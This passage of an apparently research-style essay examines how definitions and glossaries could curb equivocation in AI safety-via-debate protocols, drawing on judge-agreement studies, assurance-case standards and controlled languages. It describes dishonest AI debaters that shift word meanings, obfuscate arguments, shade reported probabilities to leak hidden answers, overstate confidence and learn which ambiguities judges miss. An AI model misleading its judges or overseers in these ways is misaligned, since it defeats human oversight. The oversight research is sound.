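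A judge may also notice an inconsistency and fail to act on it. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports on 51 debates, most of which involved a model arguing under formal dialogue rules derived from Mackenzie's. Players could assert or withdraw statements, question or challenge their opponent's statements, and demand that the opponent resolve a conflict. In early tests, the model sometimes questioned every statement its opponent made, so the researchers limited the number of questions. A right to demand definitions would probably need a similar limit.

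Five professional annotators and four other models then scored the debates. One criterion was whether a debater's reasons were consistent with each other and with the main claim, which is the closest any of these four studies comes to checking how a term is used. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on this criterion at 0.6 and Phi-3.5 at 0. The annotators agreed with each other at an average of 0.86 across the criteria for arguments.

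De Wynter and Yuan also compared each judge's choice of winner with the points that judge had given the arguments. The side with more points won 73% of the time with human annotators and 55% of the time on average with models, but less than 40% of the time with o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. A model that marks a debater down for using "safe" in two senses might therefore still name that debater the winner. If a debater is supposed to lose a claim that depended on a breach, having the protocol remove the claim would be safer than trusting the judge to account for the breach.

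Human judges also have weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Language models wrote the 68 debates, which were based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a manipulative style. It leaned heavily on what it had said first, made its speeches longer, argued fallaciously, or used needless technical jargon.

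On average, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The interval for each individual style included zero. For jargon, for example, the estimate was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8.

Jargon is the style most relevant to definitions, because a glossary makes any debate sound more technical and a judge might reward a debater for seeming exact. But this experiment used deliberately empty jargon, while a good definition adds information. The fallacious speeches are even less informative, since equivocation was not among the seven fallacies Liu and colleagues used. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary attempts at manipulation may have a smaller effect.

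Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the order caused this difference, whoever defines a term first may also have an advantage. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and there were only four stories, so the suspects accused first may have looked guiltier regardless of order.

The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This may be because people discount a trick once they notice it. It may also be because participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

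Finally, a judge can apply every definition correctly and reach the right verdict, yet still be left with a slanted picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. One debater works through a long computation and reports a probability for each step. The opponent can dispute a report, but the judge rejects it only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can adjust the reports up or down to hint at the answer to a question the judge never asked. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by having the cross-examiner look for errors that persist over several rounds.

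Their debaters exchange numbers, so the model isn't direct evidence about definitions. But debaters can shade words in the same way. A debater can describe water with 8 units of a contaminant as "within the limit" or "close to the limit". Both are true if the limit is 10, and a definition of "safe" doesn't prevent the debater from choosing the more alarming phrase every time.

### "Safe-1" or "s88"

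Replacing a word with a code is one way to stop a judge from going back to the word's ordinary meaning. A label such as "safe-1" reminds the judge that the meaning is in the glossary, but a bare code such as "s88" goes further because it has no ordinary meaning. The bare code should also be immune to the weakening that Goworek and Dubossarsky observed, since nobody uses "s88" in everyday sentences. They list invented vocabulary among the things future work should test.

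On invented statutes, GPT-3 did about equally well with made-up words and with codes, and got 22% of the simplest questions wrong with either. So a model can still look up the wrong entry when a term has no ordinary meaning. Removing that meaning may also make reasoning harder. Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite work by Saparov and He, who found that GPT-3 reasoned less well the less a problem overlapped with its knowledge of the real world. A human judge might have similar trouble. She would probably notice something odd about "water containing arsenic is safe" but not about "water containing arsenic is s88", and a dozen such codes would make a debate tiring to follow.

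"Safe-1" is easier to remember than a neutral label, but the judge still reads the word "safe" each time and may think of health instead of the legal limit. None of the experiments described here compares a familiar word with a neutral label while keeping the definition the same.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give three groups of judges the same debate tree, with the term written as "safe", "safe-1" or "s88". They could use a case where the definition and the ordinary meaning lead to opposite verdicts, such as the well water with 8 units. In half the debates, someone could use "safe" in its ordinary sense just before the final claim. A fourth group could read "below the legal limit of 10 units" instead of a label, so they would have nothing to look up or remember. Comparing how often each group's verdicts follow the definition would show whether labels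 work, and whether they work better than writing the definition out.

Labels are useful regardless of the result, because they also show the judge that a bridge claim needs checking. The bridge claim about the well reads "if this water is safe-1, it is safe to drink". Without the label, it would sound true whatever the glossary says.

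## What have safety engineers learned from putting definitions into argument graphs?

Safety engineers have written down something like bridge claims for years. Before an aircraft system or a nuclear waste store starts operating, its developers often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's debate-based sketch is a safety case for an AI system. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments of this kind about security and other properties.

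A safety case is structured much like a debate tree, with a broad claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and test results or inspections at the bottom. Safety engineers also have to decide where to put definitions. They can attach a definition to a claim as a note, keep it in a shared vocabulary, or make it part of the argument, where someone has to defend it.

### Notes and vocabularies

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, sets out GSN, a popular way of drawing safety cases. GSN calls a claim a "goal", and an author can attach a "context" element that explains how to read it. One real safety case for European air traffic has the top goal "the airspace is safe". A context element could add that "safe" means having no more accidents per flight hour than today. Nobody has to argue for a definition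 given this way.

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), a standard from the computer industry consortium Object Management Group, lets different programs exchange safety cases. It also provides a "terminology package" where authors can store terms, phrases built from those terms, and categories for grouping them. They can then build a claim from a template with slots for stored terms instead of typing it out. Two claims about "the iceberg" built this way would refer to the same entry, much as they would with a glossary node.

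The vocabulary is meant to keep the meaning of terms consistent, but the standard does little to enforce this. In version 2.2, a term must have a name and a string of text, while a description and a reference to an outside source are optional. A vocabulary could therefore list "safe" without defining it and still conform. Authors may also type their claims as ordinary text and ignore the vocabulary.

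OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest approved version, and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026. The only terminology change OMG mentions for 2.3 is that categories can contain other categories. A marked-up draft of the metamodel proposes an optional link from each claim to its subject, which would be more useful for catching shifts in meaning. If one claim about "the iceberg" linked to the ice and another to the ice with its trapped air, a reader could see the difference in the graph.

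Storing a definition as context also affects how a critic can attack it. When SCSC translates GSN into SACM, a GSN assumption becomes a claim marked "assumed", but a GSN context does not become a claim. SACM reserves labels such as "defeated" and "needs support" for assertions, so a critic cannot apply them to the definition. However, SACM treats the link between a context and a claim as an assertion, so a critic can mark that link as defeated. This suits stipulative definitions, because a stipulated meaning of "safe" can be the wrong one for the claim even though it can't be false.

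The notations sometimes use the same word differently. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) notes in a footnote that "element" includes the links between nodes in SACM but only the nodes in GSN.

### Replacing a claim with a more exact one

Claims-Arguments-Evidence, another widely used notation, can make a definition part of the argument through a step called concretion, which replaces a general claim with a more exact one. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) builds on this notation with a stricter method that allows only five kinds of step. Besides concretion, a step can divide a claim into parts, carry a property over from one description of the system to another, calculate a value, or bring in evidence.

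A concretion step usually has a side-claim that justifies the replacement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of replacing "the system shall be correct" with "the system shall satisfy its HLR" (high-level requirements). The table applies their example to a system that warns pilots when they are flying too low. The side-claim and the defeater are invented to complete the step.

| Part of the step | Wording |
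|---|---|
| General claim | The warning system is correct. |
| Exact claim | The warning system satisfies its high-level requirements. |
| Side-claim | If the warning system satisfies these requirements, it does everything that a correct warning system must do. |
| Defeater aimed at the side-claim | The requirements don't say what the system must do when the altitude sensor freezes. |

A defeater is a recorded doubt, worded as a specific claim that someone can confirm or refute. If the requirements do cover a frozen sensor, the authors refute the defeater and can keep it on file, so that later readers with the same doubt can see the answer. If the defeater is right, they have to repair the step. They might add a requirement about frozen sensors, or they might keep the existing argument but weaken its claim to "the system is correct as long as the sensor works." They would then need a separate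 argument for flights on which the sensor fails.

Safety engineers can also accept a doubt without resolving it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults but has a small chance of a third. The engineers may accept this doubt if the remaining risk is small enough, but they must do so consciously and record it. Under the debate rules described so far, a judge cannot accept a definition while noting a minor doubt about it.

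The side-claim does the same job as the bridge claim about the well water. The exact claim can itself contain a vague word. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, calls for developers to establish "software load control". It describes this as loading the right files "with appropriate safeguards", which leaves open what counts as appropriate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evidence refer to a separate technical account of what load control means and which safeguards it needs.

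They call such an account a theory. Experts write and check it once, and authors can then use it in many safety cases. It can include a piece of argument with a blank for the system's name, along with side-claims that authors must establish each time they use it. For example, one theory covers requirements written in Honeywell's notation, CLEAR, and authors must show that their requirements are in CLEAR before applying it. A glossary for debates could work the same way. An entry that defines "safe" for adults drinking well water could require anyone who uses it to show that the drinkers are adults.

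### When subclaims must entail their parent

Assurance 2.0 requires each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the subclaim and side-claim together must entail the parent claim, not just make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a step without this property "harbors an anonymous doubt", because something must be missing between the subclaims and the parent. They want authors to find the missing piece and write it down.

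Any argument can pass this test if its author adds the side-claim "if S, then C". The conclusion then follows, however bad the argument is, so the test doesn't separate good definitions from bad ones. It does turn an unstated assumption into a claim that a critic can attack.

Vague wording makes it impossible to check whether one claim entails another, because entailment depends on what the claims mean. Readers can't tell whether satisfying the requirements makes the warning system correct unless they know what "correct" means. A lenient reader may accept the step while a strict one rejects it, and both may be right on their own readings.

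The SACM standard contains an example of this, apparently by accident. To illustrate what an argument is, it gives the premises "All complex systems are susceptible to failure" and "Failures can lead to accidents", and the conclusion "Accidents can occur in complex safety-critical systems".

The second premise has two readings. If it means that some failures can lead to accidents, it is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since those failures might occur only in other systems. If it means that any failure can, the conclusion follows, but the premise is doubtful because many failures are harmless. This is the X1/X2 pattern again, even though the writers had no reason to deceive anyone and the conclusion is surely true. Defining a "safety-critical" system as one in which any failure can cause an accident would repair the argument, because the conclusion would then follow from the first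 premise and the definition. But few real systems would be safety-critical in that sense.

Software can check only part of this. In Bloomfield and Rushby's tool, a claim that links two steps exists as a single node. The lower step supports that node and the upper step uses it, so the wording can't differ between them, but the meaning can, and detecting that takes human judgement. For example, the node could be "There are two primes between 5 and 10", supported by a count that includes 5 but used in a sum that excludes it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an argument logically valid but unsound, because the lower step establishes a different claim from the one the upper step needs.

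They use a story from the Second World War to illustrate the value of matching words closely. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would help most, and had counted bullet holes in planes that returned from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. It seems natural to argue that the fuselage has the heaviest damage of these parts, so armour there would do most to help planes survive.

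But the first claim is about damage and the second is about survival, so linking them requires a further claim about how damage affects survival. Anyone who tries to write that claim will notice that every plane in the sample survived. The figures show that a plane can survive many hits to the fuselage. Planes with heavy damage to the engine probably didn't come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no bullet holes. Wald worked this out without Assurance 2.0, so the story illustrates the kind of error the method is supposed to catch but doesn't prove that the method catches it.

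Doubt about the side-claim limits confidence in the whole argument. Suppose reviewers are 99% confident that the warning system satisfies its requirements, but only 80% confident that the requirements capture correctness. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to combine these figures. Multiplying them gives about 79%, and the more cautious method, which adds the doubts of 1% and 20%, also leaves 79%. Further testing of the system could raise the result to 80% at most. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such calculations only for arguments that have already passed the logical check, mainly to decide where more work is worthwhile.

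The demand for entailment may be too strict for many debates. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize this approach for not adequately representing informal argument. They adopt the label "with pride" for safety cases, but say that debates may use the informal kind of argument she had in mind. Even in safety cases they allow exceptions. In a debate about whether 8 units of a contaminant are harmful, the studies would probably support a conclusion without entailing it. A judge who rejected every step that lacked entailment would reject most honest arguments.

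### Fallacies in three safety cases

These notations give authors somewhere to put definitions, but that doesn't guarantee clear arguments. For their 2006 conference paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for mistakes in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately, noted reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

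| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Fallacies found | "Fallacious use of language" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | Nine pages of GSN | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of bulleted text | 2 | 0 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | Two pages of GSN | 14 | 6 |

In total, 10 of the 45 fallacies involved language. Greenwell and colleagues don't give separate counts for ambiguity and equivocation, so the figures don't show how often a word changed its meaning between claims. The proportion involving language also depends on how repeated fallacies are counted. In the first case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same faulty inference. Counting it once would raise the proportion from 4 of 29 to 4 of 15.

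The only case without a language fallacy was written as ordinary text, but three cases on different subjects can't establish that GSN makes language worse. Both airspace cases were also preliminary, and the reviewers read only their GSN parts, so they may have missed explanations elsewhere. However, a definition in a separate document is of little use to someone reading the graph.

The disagreement between the reviewers may matter more for debate than the totals. In the first case, each reviewer found two instances of ambiguous language, and none were the same. If two careful readers find entirely different ambiguities in nine pages, there are probably others that neither noticed. They agreed better on the third case, where one reviewer found six instances and the other found two of those six. A debate protocol that relies on the opponent to notice unclear words might therefore miss quite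 a few, even if the opponent is trying hard.

Some of the mistakes that Greenwell and colleagues classified under other headings also depend on a change of words. One claim in the first safety case is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of its four premises is about validity. The other three are that somebody has specified various parts of the training. A training programme can be completely specified and still teach the wrong things. The reviewers treated this as irrelevant evidence. In a debate tree, it might look like a successful attempt to define "valid" as "specified".

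Greenwell and colleagues then listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to watch for. Five concern language, including ambiguity, equivocation and vagueness. The list also includes circular definition, in which an author defines a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true. A debater who defines "safe" as "below the legal limit" does something very similar. Greenwell and colleagues left out formal errors because software can check purely deductive arguments. One of these errors is the four-term fallacy, which often comes from using one word in two senses, and a program that compares only the words would miss it.

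The study shows that ambiguous language can survive in serious technical arguments written in a notation that has a place for definitions. Writing about more recent practice, Bloomfield and Rushby say that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently in their claims, but they don't give a figure. None of this shows whether definitions reduce mistakes. That would require comparing similar safety cases with and without definitions, or reviewers with and without a glossary.

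### Checking the wording by machine

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) points out that reviewing a safety case by hand takes scarce and expensive expertise. Language models might make review cheaper. In a May 2024 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby say they are exploring the use of models such as ChatGPT to rewrite claims in more consistent language.

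*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a more elaborate method. A language model turns each claim into a small graph of things and relations, using a standard list of concepts. A logic program then checks the graphs for contradictions. For the iceberg, the graphs might show that one claim treats the trapped air as part of the iceberg and another treats it as separate.

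The logic program can be exact, but it checks only the language model's translation. If the model translates both uses of "the iceberg" into the same concept, the program can't detect the shift in meaning. The note describes this method in a single line and gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how well the method works. Anyone adapting it for debate would need to test the translation step first, preferably on arguments written to fool it.

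### Authors without a rival

Engineers who write safety cases have a stake in the outcome, since their employer usually wants the system approved. But they have to satisfy reviewers and regulators, and they can expect to answer for a bad argument after an accident. Greenwell and colleagues left malicious fallacies out of their list because they assumed that safety cases contain no deliberate deception. SACM similarly relies on professional ethics to ensure that people present only arguments they believe. Neither assumption holds for a debater trained to win. An engineer's ambiguous sentences are usually accidental, but such a debater would learn over many debates which ambiguities the judge misses.

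Having a rival should also make it easier to find problems in an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby worry about confirmation bias and urge authors to look for defeaters in their own arguments. Their tool treats a step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it, so a step with an unnoticed problem is accepted. A debater rewarded for winning already has a reason to look for defeaters in its rival's argument.

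The same incentive could make defeaters much less useful. Bloomfield and Rushby note that authors could inflate their count of resolved doubts by recording trivial variations of the same doubt. An opponent in a debate could raise such variations to hold up a sound argument indefinitely, so raising a defeater would need a limit or a penalty, as amending a definition does.

Readers of a safety case can also see more of the argument than a debate judge can. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to understand the whole argument, then examine in detail only the parts that concern them. An evaluator who suspects that "correct" has changed its meaning can look up both uses, while a debate judge may see only one. Side-claims would help such a judge only if the protocol displayed them with the claims they support, or let the debate end on a side-claim.

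## What does precision cost?

Every definition a protocol displays beside a claim gives the judge more to read, and debate is useful only because the judge can decide after reading very little. Rules that require exact wording can also limit what debaters can express, and can hurt honest debaters as well as dishonest ones.

### 250 characters

Under the 2020 rules, a claim and the two to four smaller claims supporting it share 250 characters. With four supporting claims, that is 50 characters each. A short version of the iceberg argument fits easily:

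- When the air escapes, the water spills over.
- The iceberg's displacement increases.
- If it increases, the water spills over.

These sentences take up 120 characters. Suppose the debater has to add: "The iceberg's displacement" means the volume below the waterline of the ice and any air sealed inside it. This definition takes another 106 characters, which nearly doubles the length of the argument and leaves 24 characters, too few to describe the tray test for "spills over" or to make a third supporting claim.

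A debater could also dispute the words in the definition, for example by asking whether "sealed" covers a bubble with a hairline crack. Suppose every definition takes 30 words and introduces two new disputed terms. The original term needs one definition, and the four levels below it need 2, 4, 8 and 16. The glossary then has 31 entries and 930 words, and the last 16 entries contain 32 terms that are still undefined. Reading the glossary at 250 words a minute would take the judge almost four of the ten minutes that the OpenAI team allowed.

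These numbers are invented, but they show that the number of new disputed terms matters more than the length of each entry. If each definition introduces only one new disputed term, the same five levels require five definitions and 150 words. If, on average, only half of the definitions introduce one, the debaters can expect to need at most two definitions in total, however many levels they allow. They can introduce fewer disputed terms by writing definitions in words that both sides already accept.

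A tight limit may also change how debaters write. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* notes that speakers in American policy debate, who have a fixed time for each speech, read aloud at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Its author asks whether AI debaters with a text limit would turn to compressed, inhuman language. A glossary would make this easy, because a debater could replace any long phrase with a short label. This would shorten the transcript but give the judge more to look up.

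### A state with a trillion digits

More space would not always help. Barnes and colleagues show this with the long computation whose states the judge can read only in summary. They describe it as running on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes its memory one step at a time. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the problem.

If n is 40, the machine takes about a trillion steps. With exact states, the honest debater could keep attacking the half that contains an error, and after 40 halvings only one step would be left for the judge to check.

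Now suppose that each state has a trillion binary digits and the judge can read only a million. There are far more possible states than descriptions, so the number of states that fit the average description is about 300 billion digits long. The honest debater can ask about individual digits, but after a million questions, the dishonest debater has committed to only a millionth of the state and can still choose the rest.

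Because of this freedom, questions can't show which half is wrong once the start, middle and end are all summaries. The honest debater would have to rule out exponentially many versions of the middle state.

Better definitions don't solve this problem, because every digit already has an exact meaning. The judge lacks the digits themselves. The dishonest debater could define the middle state in a few words as "the state of the machine after half of its steps", which fits exactly one state. But the judge still wouldn't know that state's digits, and the debaters could disagree about them.

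A debate in which the judge reads the whole transcript can't settle questions beyond PSPACE. A computer with enough memory to store one transcript can work out who would win a perfectly played debate by trying every possible continuation in turn and backtracking, however long that takes. Definitions are part of the transcript, so they can't raise this limit, though in theory cross-examination does.

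An ordinary dispute about displacement is much easier, since a paragraph could specify everything that matters. The Turing-machine argument is more relevant to questions whose answers depend on a huge number of details at once, such as whether a very large program could ever leak private data.

### Exact languages that express less

Debaters could argue in a controlled natural language instead of defining words one at a time. Such a language is constructed from a natural one but has a more restricted vocabulary, grammar or set of meanings. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, describes 100 of them based on English, the oldest from 1930. He rates each from 1 to 5 for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. The table shows five of them between ordinary English and propositional logic, a formal language that joins whole statements with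 words such as "and" and "not".

| Language | Main feature | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | No restrictions | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| E-Prime | No form of the verb "to be" | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic English | 850 root words, including 18 verbs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | Sentences that a program can translate into logic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
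| Formalized-English | Allows variables and statements about statements | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sowa's syllogisms | A few patterns, such as "Every A is a B" | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Propositional logic | Only whole statements and connecting words | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Among the 100 languages, the more precise ones tended to be less expressive (rank correlation −0.66) and less natural (−0.67). A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. More precise languages also tended to be simpler (0.90), but Kuhn's "simplicity" measures how few pages it takes to describe the language completely, not how easy it is to learn.

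No controlled language in the survey that is as expressive as English scores above 2 for precision. As far as Kuhn can tell, a language with top marks on all four scales is practically impossible, and he concludes that "compromises have to be made".

Kuhn's ratings cover only languages people have built, so they don't prove that every precise language must be inexpressive. He had to guess some of the ratings, and a language that hardly anyone used counts as much as one that a whole industry adopted. Formalized-English combines full precision with high expressiveness, but "healthy bird" becomes "bird with chrc a good health". A lay judge would need training to follow a debate in it.

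A debater limited to Sowa's syllogisms could write "Every iceberg is a floater" but not "If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over". This restriction would prevent both the dishonest argument and the honest reply.

Debaters who adopted a language with Kuhn's top score for precision would lose expressiveness and still need a glossary, because the most troublesome ambiguity would remain. Kuhn's "precision" describes how far the text of a sentence determines its meaning, and he deliberately leaves out the problem of connecting words to things in the world. "Every iceberg is a floater" therefore belongs to a language with the top score even if nobody has decided whether "iceberg" includes the trapped air.

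Milder restrictions may have very few drawbacks. Kuhn cites two studies in which a simplified English for the aerospace industry significantly improved readers' comprehension, especially of complex texts and among non-native speakers. Other studies found similar effects that were not statistically significant. This language scores only 2 for precision but gets the top score for expressiveness and naturalness. In languages one level lower in naturalness, single sentences still read well, but Kuhn finds that whole texts seem clumsy and repetitive. A debate format could adopt similarly simple rules, such as always using the same word for the same thing, without making judges learn a new language.

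### Cases nobody foresaw

Debaters could not write definitions that cover every possible case, even with an expressive language and unlimited space. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things we know from experience have "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the facts nor anything people have said or done so far settles whether the word applies.

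Waismann's examples include a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts add a more realistic case from Simon Blackburn's philosophical dictionary. The word "mother" seems perfectly clear until technology lets one woman produce the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up.

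Open texture differs from the vagueness of "tall", which people can reduce by agreeing that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. As Waismann put it, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." People can add rules only for cases they have thought of, and Waismann's reason, as Margalit summarises it in *Open Texture*, is that we cannot envisage every situation in which we might apply a word. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces this to the fact that our descriptions of the world are incomplete.

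Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold". They think these words pick out real divisions in nature, so that scientists can discover whether a new case belongs. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and that definition may never need correction. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the underlying theory, but point out that it is hard to tell which words work like this. "Safe" probably doesn't, because what counts as safe depends on people's purposes.

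The village well example shows that a definition can leave a new case undecided. Suppose a glossary defines "safe-1" as "below the legal limit of 10 units" of the contaminant. Chemists then discover a second form of the contaminant, which the standard test misses. The well water has 8 units of the known form and 4 of the new one. Nobody had the second form in mind when setting the limit, so the definition doesn't settle whether to count 8 units or 12.

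Once such a case has appeared, it is usually easy to resolve. Shapiro and Roberts describe how people can simply decide the case, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". In a debate with binding definitions, however, a debater would have to amend the entry and reargue every claim that relied on it. An honest debater may have to do this extra work because of a problem they could not have foreseen.

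Open texture is a good reason to allow definitions to be amended, but a weak reason to do without them. Shapiro and Roberts observe that people make terms precise enough for the purpose at hand, and a debate about one well doesn't need a definition that covers every conceivable liquid. Open texture is more likely to cause problems when AI systems debate new technologies or scientific discoveries, which existing terms may not fit.

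### When honesty takes more words

A rule that punishes imprecision also penalizes honest debaters, who have just as little space as dishonest ones, and it may harm the honest debaters more.

Barnes and Christiano explain that an expert can often give a compact argument using sophisticated concepts that a layperson lacks, and that the argument becomes much longer without those concepts. The expert may also trust a concept because of experience and intuition rather than any argument from simpler principles. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle for a layperson with a written argument whose every step the layperson can check.

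Honest arguments about physics puzzles can get long. In attempts to write them out, the trees already had around 30 claims each when less than half of each tree was written. In an iceberg argument with more than 20 claims, only one branch had reached a point that a judge could decide. The honest side would probably have lost if the debate had ended on one particular claim. To repair that claim, the debater would have had to account for every force on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

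A physicist who knows that a floating object displaces its own weight of water can quickly see that losing the trapped air makes hardly any difference. To persuade a judge, she may have to define "displacement" and "weight" and explain why they are connected. Her opponent can appeal to the familiar idea that things that sink lower push more water aside. A false explanation in everyday words may need fewer definitions than a true one that depends on an unfamiliar concept.

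Each additional definition also gives an honest debater another chance to make a mistake. If she has a 5% chance of accidentally departing from each definition, her chance of departing from at least one rises from 23% with 5 definitions to 80% with 31.

Judges can also mistake exactness for accuracy. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem for probabilities. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. Such claims turn out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater's figure is closer. A debater trained only to win as often as possible would therefore learn to overstate its confidence.

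Barnes and Christiano solve this by scoring the debaters on how much the outcome favours one stated probability over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 claims, the debater gains about 2 points and loses more than 10. But this works only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim is true. If a debater says that water becomes unsafe at exactly 5 units when the evidence supports only a range from 4 to 6, there may be no later result that exposes the false precision.

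### Defining less, later or elsewhere

Debaters can save the most space by leaving a word undefined whenever all its plausible meanings lead to the same verdict, as with the well water at 3 and 12 units.

In the invented glossary with 31 entries, the debaters could define only one disputed term at each level of the debate tree, just as they follow only one disputed claim. The judge would then read 5 definitions totaling 150 words instead of all 31 totaling 930. But a dishonest debater could later shift the meaning of one of the 26 undefined terms, so selective definition depends on an opponent who can tell which terms matter.

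Definition on demand avoids having to guess this at the start, but the explanation still takes up space. In cross-examination, the question and the answer may each run to 200 characters, so one exchange can be longer than the 250 characters allowed for a whole argument. Under the full 2020 rules, a debater who uses cross-examination in a round can't also make an argument, so the honest debater may have to give one up because the opponent was unclear. A different rule could count the answer against the character limit of the debater whose wording caused the problem, but the opponent could then use up that debater's space with needless questions.

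A shared glossary spreads the reading over many debates. If the same judge used the 930-word glossary in 50 debates, it would add fewer than 19 words of reading per debate on average. But a shared vocabulary can grow large. The first controlled English at Caterpillar, the machinery company, had fewer than 1,000 terms, each with a fairly broad meaning. According to Kuhn, its successor had about 70,000 terms with narrower meanings, and a writing tool that enforced the restrictions. A debate judge could not learn that many terms and would need similar software.

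A shared glossary may fit a particular question badly, and any mistake in it affects every debate that uses it. AI debaters would also see the same entries repeatedly in training, giving them many chances to learn which ones judges tend to misread.

Debaters can also keep long definitions out of the text that the judge reads. Similarly, in the OpenAI team's untested game for teams of two, both debaters could see notes that the judge could not.

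A mathematical result suggests that the judge might need only a small part of a long record. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of small logic gates, each of which takes two inputs and produces a 0 or a 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose and checks its output against its two inputs. With about a million gates, it takes 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 to give its inputs and output, so the judge reads 23 bits of a record with more than a million.

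Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Their result saves the judge time, but debate can still settle only essentially the same class of problems, PSPACE.

This is harder to apply to definitions in words. Everyone in the mathematical model knows what each gate is supposed to do, so a judge can check one without reading anything around it. A judge who reads only one line of a long definition may misunderstand it, just as "between 5 and 10" was misleading without the neighbouring claim about the primes up to 5. Long definitions also take time to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) aims to settle hard problems with few questions to human judges, but even a few questions can take a long time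 to answer if each comes with a page of definitions.

The debaters in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model are also all-powerful, so Bob always finds the faulty gate if there is one. A realistic debater may miss it, as obfuscated arguments show. A judge can safely leave most of a long definition unread only if the opponent reliably finds the line that matters.

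## Who should control the definitions?

A debater can win without making a false statement if it controls how everyone approaches the question. Barnes and colleagues noticed that in OpenAI's early debates, the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this case than when the honest debater built the case.

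Definitions are an easy way to get that control. Once the judge in the village well example accepts that "safe" means "below the legal limit of 10 units", the debate becomes about a measurement, and an opponent who brings up health seems to be changing the subject.

The OpenAI team had both debaters write at the same time to keep either side from gaining that control. A debate could similarly have each side enter its definitions before seeing the other's, so that neither could set the terms by speaking first. But the judge might end up with two definitions of "safe", and somebody would have to decide which one counts.

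### Why debaters fight over words

A debater who defines "safe" water as water below the legal limit chooses the word "safe" for its effect on people, since an invented word would be just as clear. In 1938, the philosopher C. L. Stevenson called this kind of move a persuasive definition, which changes what a word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval it expresses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* retells Stevenson's example of a disagreement over the word "culture". Smith says that Jones lacks culture, citing Jones's poor grammar and lack of much formal education. Rodriguez accepts these facts but replies that culture "in the true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which Jones has in abundance. Rodriguez wants Smith to admire Jones more, and the word "culture" expresses admiration. Stevenson called such words "prizes"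 that people try to give to the qualities they favour. He also remarked that voters can't hold a politician to much if the politician has promised "justice" without first defining it.

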